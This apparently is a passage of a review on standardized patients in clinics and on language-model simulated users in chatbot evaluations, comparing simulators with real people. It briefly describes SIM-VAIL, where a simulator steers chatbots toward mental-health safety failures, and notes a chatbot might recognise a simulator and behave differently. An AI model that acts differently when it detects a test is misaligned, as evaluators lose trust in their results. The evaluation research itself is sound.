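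The 3.4-point difference between Benin's 16.4 and Tanzania's 13 can't be attributed to the standardized patients, because the two figures measure different things. The Tanzanian figure is a peak, based on what patients remembered, while the one from Benin is a median over many separate measures that surveyors recorded. The clinicians and the illnesses were different too.

The Tanzanian result does show that observation alone can produce a gap nearly as large as the one in Benin. Clinicians in Benin also had little chance to get used to the observers, who recorded an average of about four eligible consultations at each facility that had any, well short of the 10 to 15 after which the Tanzanian clinicians returned to normal. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to fill the table's empty cell by openly observing some standardized patients' consultations in the same clinics.

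### What clinicians know and what they do

Researchers can also measure the know-do gap, which is the difference between what clinicians know and what they do. They compare how clinicians respond to an open test, usually a described case called a vignette, with how they act in a covert visit.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, measured the gap between what clinicians in rural China know and what they do by using the same scripts in two tests. In the first, a vignette, an interviewer openly played a patient who began with "Doctor, I've been very thirsty recently." About a month later, actors began visiting the clinics covertly with the same complaint. In township health centres, 48.2% of clinicians correctly diagnosed type 2 diabetes in the vignette, but only 2.1% of the covert visits ended with that diagnosis.

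The very large gap for diabetes did not extend to every illness. The same township centres scored 23.8% on diagnosing angina in the vignette and 25.5% in the covert visits, so there was no gap in diagnosis. But clinicians treated angina significantly worse in the visits than in the vignettes. Researchers therefore can't assume that a know-do gap found for one illness and task will be the same for another.

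Leonard and Masatu object to any comparison of vignettes with practice because it uses two different instruments, and some doctors may be good at describing a procedure but bad at carrying it out. In *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap* (2008), they instead compared each doctor's first consultations under observation with later ones, after the effect of being observed had worn off. The average doctor normally completed about half of the recommended questions and examinations, and about 10 percentage points more when the observers first arrived. The increase showed how much more the doctor could normally have been doing.

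The size of the reaction varied by employer. In some organisations the doctors barely changed, apparently because they were already working near their best. Leonard and Masatu suspected one organisation of selling patients unnecessary laboratory tests. Its doctors ordered fewer tests when the observers arrived, while most of the other doctors ordered more. Observation seems to have moved doctors towards what they themselves considered proper, rather than simply making them do more of everything.

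### What a covert visit leaves out

Standardized patients can only present illnesses that they can feign safely, which restricts the method to a small part of medicine. King and colleagues found only 17 conditions in 45 studies of clinics in low- and middle-income countries. In the formula for the real rate of harm, standardized patients can give a good estimate of m, the chance that the clinician behaves badly, for a few types of consultation, but they give no information about q, the share of real consultations that belong to each type.

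Most standardized patient visits are first visits. A clinician may reasonably put off some questions until the patient returns, and would know a regular patient's history without asking. Aujla and colleagues warn that single visits can therefore underestimate the quality of care, and consider the method unsuitable for assessing follow-up of chronic disease. Luck and Peabody tried to reduce the problem by choosing cases that required immediate action.

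Das, Daniels and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated patients and their reality*, ran a pilot in which the actors came back when the provider asked them to. They found that the actors worked well for showing how providers respond to a given change in a patient's behaviour, but researchers still had to observe real patients to learn what patients choose to do. Actors follow a script that fixes their choices in advance, whereas real patients may give up on a treatment or try another clinic, and such choices affect the next diagnosis.

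An actor's health doesn't get better or worse, so a covert visit can't show whether good care improved it. Schwartz and colleagues made a rare attempt to trace the effects on real patients. They gave clinicians feedback after two covert visits and then sent two more actors. The share of expected care that clinicians provided rose from 46% to 56%. The researchers also compared insurance claims for the practices' real patients with claims from similar practices that had received no feedback. Costs grew less in the practices that received feedback for diabetes and depression, but more for smoking, cancer screening and back pain.

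Schwartz and colleagues had predicted lower diabetes costs if clinicians became better at helping patients take their medication. The claims showed slower growth in these costs, but the covert visits showed almost no change in this behaviour. Clinicians identified the reason for missed medication in 59% of cases before the feedback and 60% afterwards, and addressed it in 51% before and 50% afterwards. Something other than the behaviour the actors were measuring probably slowed the growth in costs. An insurer's costs are also a distant proxy for health.

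Another weakness is the small number of actors. Pachanov and colleagues found a median of about 200 contacts per report but only eight standardized patients. If one actor is more likeable or talkative than another, that difference affects every visit the actor makes. If differences between actors account for 5% of the variation in scores, 200 visits split equally among eight actors are about as informative as 91 independent visits. The problem is worse in a test where a single language model plays every user.

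Readers often can't tell how well the actors performed. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients (USPs)* (2025) covers 128 articles, 92% of them on care outside hospital wards. For 48 of the studies, the reviewers found no information on whether clinicians had detected the actors. Only 62% of the articles reported any measure of reliability or fidelity, meaning how consistently the actors played and scored the case and how closely they kept to it. The method's reputation comes from careful studies such as Luck and Peabody's, and studies without such checks may be less accurate.

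### What AI evaluators can borrow

The strict scripting used with standardized patients carries over to AI testing almost unchanged. An evaluator can give a simulated user a fixed opening and a list of facts to reveal only on request, then read trial transcripts to see whether it reveals any of them too early. *Clinical Recognition, Safe Triage, and Pharmacovigilance Reporting Readiness*, a study of pharmacies in Jordan, used a similar process with human actors. Before the first real visit, its six actors rehearsed until each could deliver the required information without volunteering the rest, then completed 36 recorded practice encounters, which two people scored independently. The two scorers agreed on 88.9% to 97.2% of the judgements for each item.

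Evaluators can also use the remedy that the Benin researchers proposed for their own script. When some real patients volunteer a symptom and others don't, the researchers advised sending one actor who mentions it and another who waits to be asked. Combining the two results requires data from real people on how common each kind of patient is. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (2017) used a survey for a similar purpose, asking 2,022 heads of households where they would go, or had gone, with a cough and fever that lasted two weeks. A survey of how people approach a chatbot when they are in distress could provide similar information about q.

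Recording is easier in AI testing than in a clinic. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (2024), actors consulted Chinese doctors online and saved screenshots, so they didn't have to rely on memory. Chatbot tests produce a full transcript automatically. The judge can still misread the transcript. The choice of scoring rule also matters as much as it did for tuberculosis, so evaluators should report results under both a lenient and a strict definition of failure.

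Other strengths of the method are harder to reproduce in AI tests. Medical researchers can usually take the correct treatment from a guideline, but experts may disagree about how a chatbot should reply when a user hints at loneliness and then changes the subject. The score will then partly reflect whose opinion the evaluator adopted. A covert actor also arrives among real patients, whereas many AI tests run through a separate technical interface where every conversation is a test.

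A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations can't get used to being observed the way the Tanzanian doctors did, so waiting won't help. Human actors can notice when a script doesn't fit their own lives, as the Tanzanian trainees did with the HIV test. A language model playing a patient may follow the implausible line anyway, so evaluators need people from the group it represents to read the script first.

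## How simulated users differ from people in ordinary conversations

Most direct comparisons of simulated users with people come from everyday conversations, such as returning an order or getting help with an essay. Nobody is hurt when one of these conversations goes wrong, so researchers can collect a sample from real people to check the simulated users against. Doing the same with suicidal teenagers would be unethical.

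### How to build a simulated user

To build a simulated user, a developer starts with a goal. In τ-bench, a widely used test of AI customer-service agents, each goal is a written task, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. Researchers who have records of real conversations can instead ask a language model to summarise what each person wanted. Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for 795 conversations in *MIRRORBENCH*, and their summaries also described each person's tone and behaviour.

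The developer may add a persona, such as an adult who has just learned that they have diabetes, and instructions, such as to keep messages short. On each turn, the program gives the model the goal, the persona, the instructions and the conversation so far, and the model writes the next message. The chatbot under test then replies. This repeats until the model writes an agreed stop signal or the conversation reaches a maximum length.

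A language model simulating a user doesn't have to type and loses nothing by explaining itself repeatedly. In *ConvApparel*, an article on Google's research into simulated shoppers, Meshi and Goldman (2026) find it unsurprising that models play frustrated users badly, since developers train most of them to be helpful assistants. These models have learned to write clear, complete and courteous text, and they keep doing so when they play customers.

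Two findings fit this explanation. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT models stayed in the user's role better when the software labelled their own messages as the assistant's and the chatbot's as the user's. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model before and after assistant training. On writing tasks, the version without assistant training behaved more like real users, though this was a preliminary experiment on one model.

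### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues had people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, which involve an airline and an online shop. For this study, the agent was GPT-5.2, a language model that could look up and change the company's records. The 451 participants formed three groups, each covering every task. Then 31 simulators played the same customers with the same agent.

The researchers compared behaviour on four measures, including communication style, which covers features such as message length and politeness. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's.

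The information measure tracks how much customers reveal and how early. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode only when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered the context and finished in three turns.

The researchers measured clarification by counting questions and expressions of doubt or certainty. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did (14.6% of messages against 7.3%). UserLM-8B, a small model trained on real users' messages, hedged in only 3% of messages.

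The last measure, reaction to errors, counts frustration, accusations and changes of plan. GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, but people used more accusatory language. The measure is based on word searches across all of a customer's messages, so it also counts reactions unrelated to the agent's errors.

Zhou and colleagues score each feature by doubling the smaller of the two values, dividing by the sum of both and multiplying by 100. Identical values score 100, and GPT-4o's politeness scores 48. Each measure's score is the average of its feature scores. Because the method compares averages, a simulator could score 100 on politeness by making every customer as polite as the average real customer, even though real customers range from curt to effusive.

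**Calibration error** measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated users is from its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates in each group, and average the five differences, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. An error of zero means the rates match in every group, and an error of 0.1 means they differ by ten percentage points on average.

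The overall index averages the four behavioural scores, a score for calibration and a score for how closely the simulator's ratings of conversations match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 came out best:

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
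| Ratings of the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Success rates (100 minus the calibration error in points) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Overall | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Style and ratings account for about two thirds of the overall gap, but some of the difference in style is cosmetic. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59% of its messages and people used one in 1.7% of theirs, a difference that is unlikely to affect whether the agent finds the right order.

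A simulator can also get the success rates right while behaving unlike a customer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between two groups of people, but its overall score was only 60.3. An evaluator who needs only a success rate might reasonably choose it over DeepSeek-V3.1, but it would be a poor choice for studying how the agent handles angry customers.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It completed more tasks when most general-purpose models played the user than it did with people, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by cooperating and volunteering information. With all four models specialised in imitating people, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, which seems right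 given their low scores on behaviour.

### Ratings that are too favourable

After each conversation, participants rated the agent, and language models rated the same conversations. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail. On average, its ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale of willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly stricter than people's.

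The disagreement may arise partly because the participants had the conversation themselves and GPT-5.1 only read it. In the full *ConvApparel* paper, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked shoppers how satisfied they had been at each turn, then had a language model and other people judge the same transcripts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, agreement with the shoppers was 0.17 for the model and 0.16 for the human readers. The model and the human readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.58. Satisfaction is evidently hard for anyone to judge from a transcript. But that doesn't explain why the errors lean towards praise. The model in this study also rated conversations with a helpful agent as more satisfying than the shoppers had.

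The automatic check in τ-bench, which compares the company's database at the end of a conversation with the expected result, is no substitute for people's ratings either. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

### People who play customers

The human baseline is also a stand-in for real customers. Zhou and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and assigned each a customer to play. None of the participants had bought the air purifier. A language model then screened the conversations for whether participants had played the role and answered the survey properly, and the researchers kept only those that passed.

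This could bias the baseline in either direction. People with no money at stake have little reason to get angry, and the screening removes careless participants, so real customers may be even less cooperative than the baseline suggests. But a paid participant may also type short messages to finish sooner.

Participants may also fail for reasons that wouldn't affect a real customer. In one τ-bench task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more. The customer has to make up to four requests, moving to the next only if the agent refuses the previous one. A participant has to learn this plan from a page of instructions, whereas a real customer would already know what they wanted.

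*Lost in Simulation* offers evidence that such mistakes matter. Participants in four countries carried out shop tasks from τ-bench, and the researchers then examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Some of the human mistakes are surely realistic, because real customers misread and forget things too. But if some come from the role-play, the agent would succeed more often with real customers than with participants, so simulators would inflate its success rate by less than the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% implies.

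### Which model plays the user, and which users it resembles

An agent's measured success rate depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o as the agent completed 67.0% of 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may be the better simulator, or it may have seen the published tasks during training. In either case, success rates from two companies are not directly comparable if the companies used different simulators.

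For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks and recruited about 40 participants for most groups. The US participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The calibration error was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers.

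Among participants aged 18 to 34, whom the researchers recruited in every country, the simulator was least accurate for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English:

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
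| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The order of the countries is uncertain. Forty people with four tasks each give about 27 conversations per level of difficulty. The calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so chance differences can't cancel out, and even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 7 points. The dialect gap across all ages is better supported, because it is based on more people and the difference in success rates remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. But dialect itself may not be the cause, because the two US groups also differed by race and the study doesn't establish how much dialect the participants used in their messages.

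Because one simulator stood in for everyone, an evaluator using it would have seen a single success rate and missed the gap between groups. Giving the simulator a nationality did not reliably reduce its calibration error. When the researchers gave it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points.

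### Does simulation understate or overstate success?

*Lost in Simulation* reports that simulated users make the agent look worse than it is on the hardest tasks. This seems to contradict the inflated success rates in Zhou and colleagues' study, but much of the conflict comes from how *Lost in Simulation* defined difficulty. Its researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes, from zero to five.

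On the three tasks that the agent never completed with the simulated user, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with US participants. The simulated rate for these tasks is zero by definition, so any success with a person counts as the simulator understating the agent's success rate. Chance also contributes to the gap. If the agent's true success rate with the simulator on a task were 31%, it would still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, and the researchers had 115 tasks from which to pick such cases.

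Across all 18 tasks, the success rate was 50.0% with the simulated user and 45.2% with US participants, so simulation overstated success on average here too. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the rate with participants was only 39%. The size of the overall gap is unreliable, because choosing equal numbers of tasks at each simulated success rate fixed the simulated average at 50%. Fresh simulated runs of the same 18 tasks would give a more reliable estimate.

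Some of the understatement on hard tasks may still be real. A simulated user tends to approach a task in much the same way each time, so if it fails once it may fail in all five runs, while different people try different approaches. To find out, researchers would have to sort the tasks by difficulty with one set of runs and measure the success rate with another.

### Missing friction in real conversations

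Liu and colleagues avoided role-play by starting from about 1,000 real chatbot conversations, on subjects from job applications to nutrition. They extracted the task from each conversation and had seven simulators attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot.

Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the simulators that relied on a prompt wrote between 309 and 2,102. Zhou and colleagues' participants were therefore probably not brief just because they were paid workers. Simulated users also praised the chatbot much more, expressed more joy and volunteered more about their relationships and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users leave out much of the friction in real conversations, such as missing context, and that tests with them may overestimate chatbots.

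Differences in spelling and grammar were less consistent. A grammar checker found far fewer errors in GPT-4o-mini's messages than in real users' messages, but GPT-5.2 with a generic persona had a slightly higher error rate than real users.

Mehri and colleagues tested whether simulators reproduce the full range of users. For each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations with real users, they had 24 simulators pursue the real user's goal. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. Software sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour, and the researchers compared the share of real users in each cluster with the share of simulated users.

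The divergence measures how much the shares differ, and is zero if they are identical. For coding, the divergence was 0.028 between two sets of real users and 0.246 between real users and the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For writing, it was 0.020 between real users and 0.411 between real users and the closest simulator, UserLM-8B.

A simulator can both miss things that people do and add things that they rarely do. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users on coding tasks, it rarely reproduced their terse messages and blunt orders, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users seldom wrote. Reweighting the results can reduce the effect of the extra thanks, but it can't account for blunt users who never appeared in the test.

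Many simulators resembled one another much more than they resembled people. In 30% of pairwise comparisons, two simulators diverged by less than 0.10. An evaluator who gets the same result with three simulators may therefore learn little more than they would from one. Mixing dissimilar simulators helped slightly. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro for some coding conversations and GPT-5.4 for the others reduced the divergence between simulated and real users from 0.246 to 0.226.

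### When a persona becomes a caricature

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated users less agreeable in a test of GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They used a new prompt to instruct it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer despite the instruction. The overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Correcting one habit can clearly make others worse, though a test of one prompt on 50 tasks can't show that prompting can't work.

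Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *RealUserSim*, which they call "Directive Amplification". Some τ-bench tasks include instructions for how the simulator should behave, such as being extremely distraught. Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, whereas GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages were more than twice as long with such instructions as without them.

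When Zhu and colleagues removed the directions, the agent's success rate on shop tasks rose with all six simulators they tested, from 61.4% to 68.4% on average. On airline tasks, removing them made almost no difference on average. Exaggerated personas thus made the shop tasks harder, while simulators' default politeness tends to make tests easier. The two errors could cancel out in a benchmark's average, even though the agent had faced some customers who were too polite and others who were too dramatic.

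Detailed personas also lead simulators to reveal too much, a habit similar to one that trainee standardized patients have to unlearn. Liu and colleagues gave some simulators a generic persona and others a detailed one written for the task. They measured how far the personal information in the messages differed from what real users disclosed, with zero meaning no difference. For GPT-5.2, the difference rose from 58.0 with the generic persona to 91.5 with the detailed one, and it also rose for the other two models.

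### Simulators based on real conversations

Developers can also base the simulator on records of how people behave. The published attempts all bring some improvement, on different measures.

For **RealUserSim**, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write profiles of 7,275 people from their real conversations with a public chatbot. Each profile contains short commands, such as to write "hmm" when hesitating, with examples from the person's own messages. They then simulated the user in each of 600 real conversations, with and without the profile, and GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one on five aspects of behaviour.

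The average match rate across the five aspects rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched in about 93% of cases either way. The average for the other four aspects, which concern personality and style, rose from 6.9% to 33.3%. That is a larger improvement than the overall rate shows, but most cases still failed to match on these aspects.

These figures depend on a single judge, which is the same model that played the users. Hathidara and colleagues found that changing the judge can change how realistic simulators appear and sometimes how they rank. The profiles also had an advantage for people with only one recorded conversation, because the commands came from the conversation the simulator was supposed to reproduce, although Zhu and colleagues removed the quoted examples.

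With these profiles, the agent's success rate fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks across six simulators. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to realistic friction. But the largest fall on shop tasks, 15.5 points, came from a simulator that, by their own account, ignored the persona instructions. Without that simulator, the average fall is 5.3 points on airline tasks and 1.1 on shop tasks.

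Some of the new failures also look artificial. One terse simulated customer didn't say which bookings to cancel, and the agent cancelled four instead of two. A real traveller might be just as terse but would probably be more careful about which flights to cancel. No people attempted the tasks in this study, so it can't show whether the lower success rates are closer to what real users would get.

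**ConvApparel** is a collection of 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. Meshi and colleagues secretly assigned some participants to a deliberately bad chatbot that misread requests and went off topic. As expected, these participants reported more frustration and less satisfaction.

The researchers built three simulators. One used only a prompt, one looked up three similar human conversations before each message, and one was trained on the human conversations. The two that used human data were closer to people on most measures, such as message length and how often they accepted a recommendation.

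Meshi and colleagues also tested whether simulators react realistically to a chatbot unlike any in their data. They gave the simulators human data only from the good chatbot, then paired them with the bad one. Both simulators with human data became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had, while the one with only a prompt stayed polite and patient. Evaluators need simulators that can do this because they use them to test chatbots that no user has tried yet. The study tried only one kind of bad chatbot, so it is unclear how well the simulators would react to other kinds.

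None of the three could pass for human. The researchers trained a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. On average, it gave the simulated conversations a 0.4% chance of being human. Even a simple program that used only words and word pairs was right 92% of the time.

Training on human data removed the most obvious signs that a conversation was simulated. A classifier that had learned to recognise only the prompted simulator labelled 96% of the trained simulator's conversations as human. An easily recognised simulator may still produce accurate success rates, unless the chatbot under test also recognises it and changes its behaviour.

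HumanLM, a Stanford project, trains models on real people's responses. Its developers first spent a month working with responses written by other language models. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua explain why they gave this up. When asked to comment on a Reddit post about whether politics and social media ruin lives, a model gave a balanced answer, or picked a side if firmly prompted to. Real commenters also mocked the post or argued that ignoring politics is a privilege.

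In a training experiment with 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 real responses, the model steadily got better at reproducing the synthetic ones but hardly improved on the real ones. A developer who looked only at the synthetic results would have thought the method worked.

Independent tests of HumanLM gave very different results. In Mehri and colleagues' coding comparison, its divergence from real users was 0.247, almost equal to the best result and much better than the 0.423 of Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size. On writing, the advantage was smaller (0.531 against 0.608). In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 46.9 out of 100, the lowest of the 31 simulators. A model can evidently learn how people comment or ask for code without learning how they deal with customer service.

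### Whether stronger models simulate people better

Stronger models do not reliably make better simulated users. Zhou and colleagues compared each simulator's score with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which chatbot gives the better answer. Among OpenAI's GPT models, higher-rated ones tended to imitate customers better. The relation was weak or absent in other model families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude Opus 4 scored slightly below the small, older Claude 3 Haiku.

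Mehri and colleagues' results are more favourable to strong models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came closest to real users among the general-purpose models. But performance improved steadily with size in only two of the four families of open models, and Llama's 8-billion-parameter model did better than its 70-billion-parameter one. Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested in both studies and may follow a well-made profile more faithfully.

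Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best simulators of people asking for code, but among the worst of the proprietary models at playing airline and shop customers. The studies used different measures as well as different tasks, so the choice of measure may explain part of the reversal. Still, an evaluator can't take a simulator's good score in one setting as evidence that it will resemble users in another, especially if those users are patients or people in distress.

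## Simulated patients and vulnerable users in chatbot safety tests

One large medical experiment compared simulated patients directly with people. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 members of the public and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. In one scenario, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name possible causes of the symptoms and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use any source they liked.

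When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the group without a chatbot. The gap is about 60 points for conditions but about 12 for the course of action, which the models often got wrong on their own.

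The researchers also had language models play the patients. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that these simulated patients got better results than people did. Bean and colleagues report that tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures with people. An evaluator who relied on such tests would have overestimated how useful the chatbots were.

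University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that people often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, slight changes in wording produced very different answers, and many answers mixed good advice with bad, which people struggled to tell apart. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* adds that some participants misunderstood or ignored the advice. A language model is badly suited to reproducing most of these problems because it has learned enough medicine to recognize which symptoms belong together and can easily process a long reply.

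The participants were also stand-ins for patients. They had no headache, and their written scenario listed the symptoms worth mentioning, which a real patient would first have to notice. But a real patient would care more about the answer and could describe the pain in more detail, so real patients might do better or worse than the participants. Still, the simulated patients missed failures that occurred even with people who were only acting.

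### Facts that arrive without a question

The three chatbots in that experiment are now old, and newer ones might get more information from a patient who is vague. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) looked at this with newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They argue that most tests of medical chatbots begin with a problem already stated clearly, whereas patients often begin with something vague or misleading.

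Hua and colleagues tested three models on four cases. In one, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." Later messages reveal abdominal pain, strange breathing, diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which together suggest a dangerous complication of diabetes. In 9 of their 12 first replies across the four cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. When the researchers told the models to ask the most urgent questions first, none of the 12 first replies began with home care, but only one model asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines.

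A fixed script hides this kind of failure because the patient mentions the insulin at a set point, whether or not the chatbot asks. The researchers therefore also ran two of the cases with a simulated patient that answered only what it was asked. Four cases with one run per condition are too few to estimate a failure rate, but larger tests that use fixed scripts have the same weakness.

In SAFE-Teen, Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers. If a chatbot never asked about something the simulated teenager was holding back, the teenager brought it up later. A real teenager might never mention it, so the test gives the chatbot a chance to respond well that a real conversation might not offer.

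Real users can also stop reading before the end of a reply. Hua and colleagues show a ChatGPT reply to the vomiting patient that opens with causes and home care and asks about medical conditions only at the end. A sick person might close the chat before reaching that question, whereas a simulated patient processes the whole reply before writing its next message.

### How mental-health tests build their users

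*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL. It combines each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six intentions, such as seeking reassurance or wanting help with a risky plan. For each of the 30 resulting profiles, a simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots.

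In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the users' messages, with instructions to stay in character and to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure. A conversation ended when the simulator judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. SIM-VAIL is therefore partly a red-team exercise, and its simulated users seek a bad answer more persistently than most people with the same condition would.

Twenty-seven doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States rated the realism of individual messages from the simulated users, each shown with the chatbot's reply. Asked whether they could imagine a real person saying this to a chatbot, they gave an average rating of 4.15 out of 5. Only ten disclosed a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist, although three psychiatrists had written the profiles. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not compare the messages with those of real users, and they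 state that the profiles are not "empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients".

Mock and colleagues did more to choose their simulator, but they had little evidence to go on. They tried seven models and had four clinicians rate two of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 Mini. The clinicians read ten conversations without knowing which model had played the teenager, and gave 24 ratings in all. Seven of Terra's 12 ratings were "very realistic", compared with four of Mini's 12. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the ratings are weak evidence that Terra is the better simulator. Clinicians later rated the simulated teenager's realism in another 30 conversations, but nobody compared its messages with those of real adolescents.

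Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested products in the form the public uses, including the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Their simulator played six personas, each at two stages of a suicidal crisis, in 960 conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring rubric and agreed with nearly all of them. Their review supports the rubric but doesn't show whether the simulated users behave like people in a crisis. Repeating the same six personas also adds little information about how other people would fare.

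Clinicians' ratings are weak evidence that a simulated chat is realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026), another chatbot safety test, cautions that it is unclear what clinicians should compare such a chat with. Many clinicians know therapy sessions best, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

*PAIR-SAFE* (2026) did compare its simulator with real clients. Researchers took conversations between clients and human counsellors, had a model write the client's next message, and measured how closely it matched the client's real message. They did the same for mismatched pairs, in which the simulated and real messages belonged to different people. If matched pairs are more alike than mismatched ones, the simulator has captured something about the individual. But clients might write differently to a chatbot than to a human counsellor.

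### Patients who have every symptom

Simulated patients can each seem plausible even if they are far too similar as a group. A clinician who reads one message or conversation at a time will not notice the similarity. *The Average Patient* (2026) measures it with questionnaires that both people and models had filled in. In one of them, the PHQ-9, respondents rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day).

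Among real people who scored 15 to 24 on a depression questionnaire, between 47% and 62% reported all of the first eight symptoms. The rest reached similar totals with fewer symptoms that troubled them more often. When 17 language models played depressed patients and reached the same totals, at least 99% of their answer sheets included all eight symptoms. Across several questionnaires, two real respondents with the same total differed from each other 1.5 to 11 times as much as two simulated patients did.

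The researchers explain the lack of variety with a limit from information theory:

H(answers) ≤ I(persona; answers) + Σₖ H(answer k | persona)

The left side, H(answers), is the total variety of the answer sheets, measured in bits. The first term on the right is the information the persona contributes to the answers, and the sum adds up the randomness that remains in each answer once the persona is fixed. A persona that only names one of four severities can contribute at most 2 bits. The models' individual answers also had little randomness, averaging 0.29 to 0.73 bits, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real respondents.

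Longer personas allow more variation in simulated answers, but models use little of the extra information. A set of 400 published client descriptions could supply up to 8.6 bits of information, enough to make every answer sheet different. The models produced distinct answer patterns for only 43% to 68% of the clients, compared with 97% to 98% for the same number of real respondents.

People are much better than language models at pretending to be patients. In a study of symptoms after an injury, 39 uninjured students pretended to be injured in the hope of a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores, a difference that could be due to chance. For each of the 17 models, the figure was 37% or less. The comparison rests on one small study of students, but it suggests that people acting as patients, like those in the Oxford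 experiment, give more realistic sets of symptoms than language models do.

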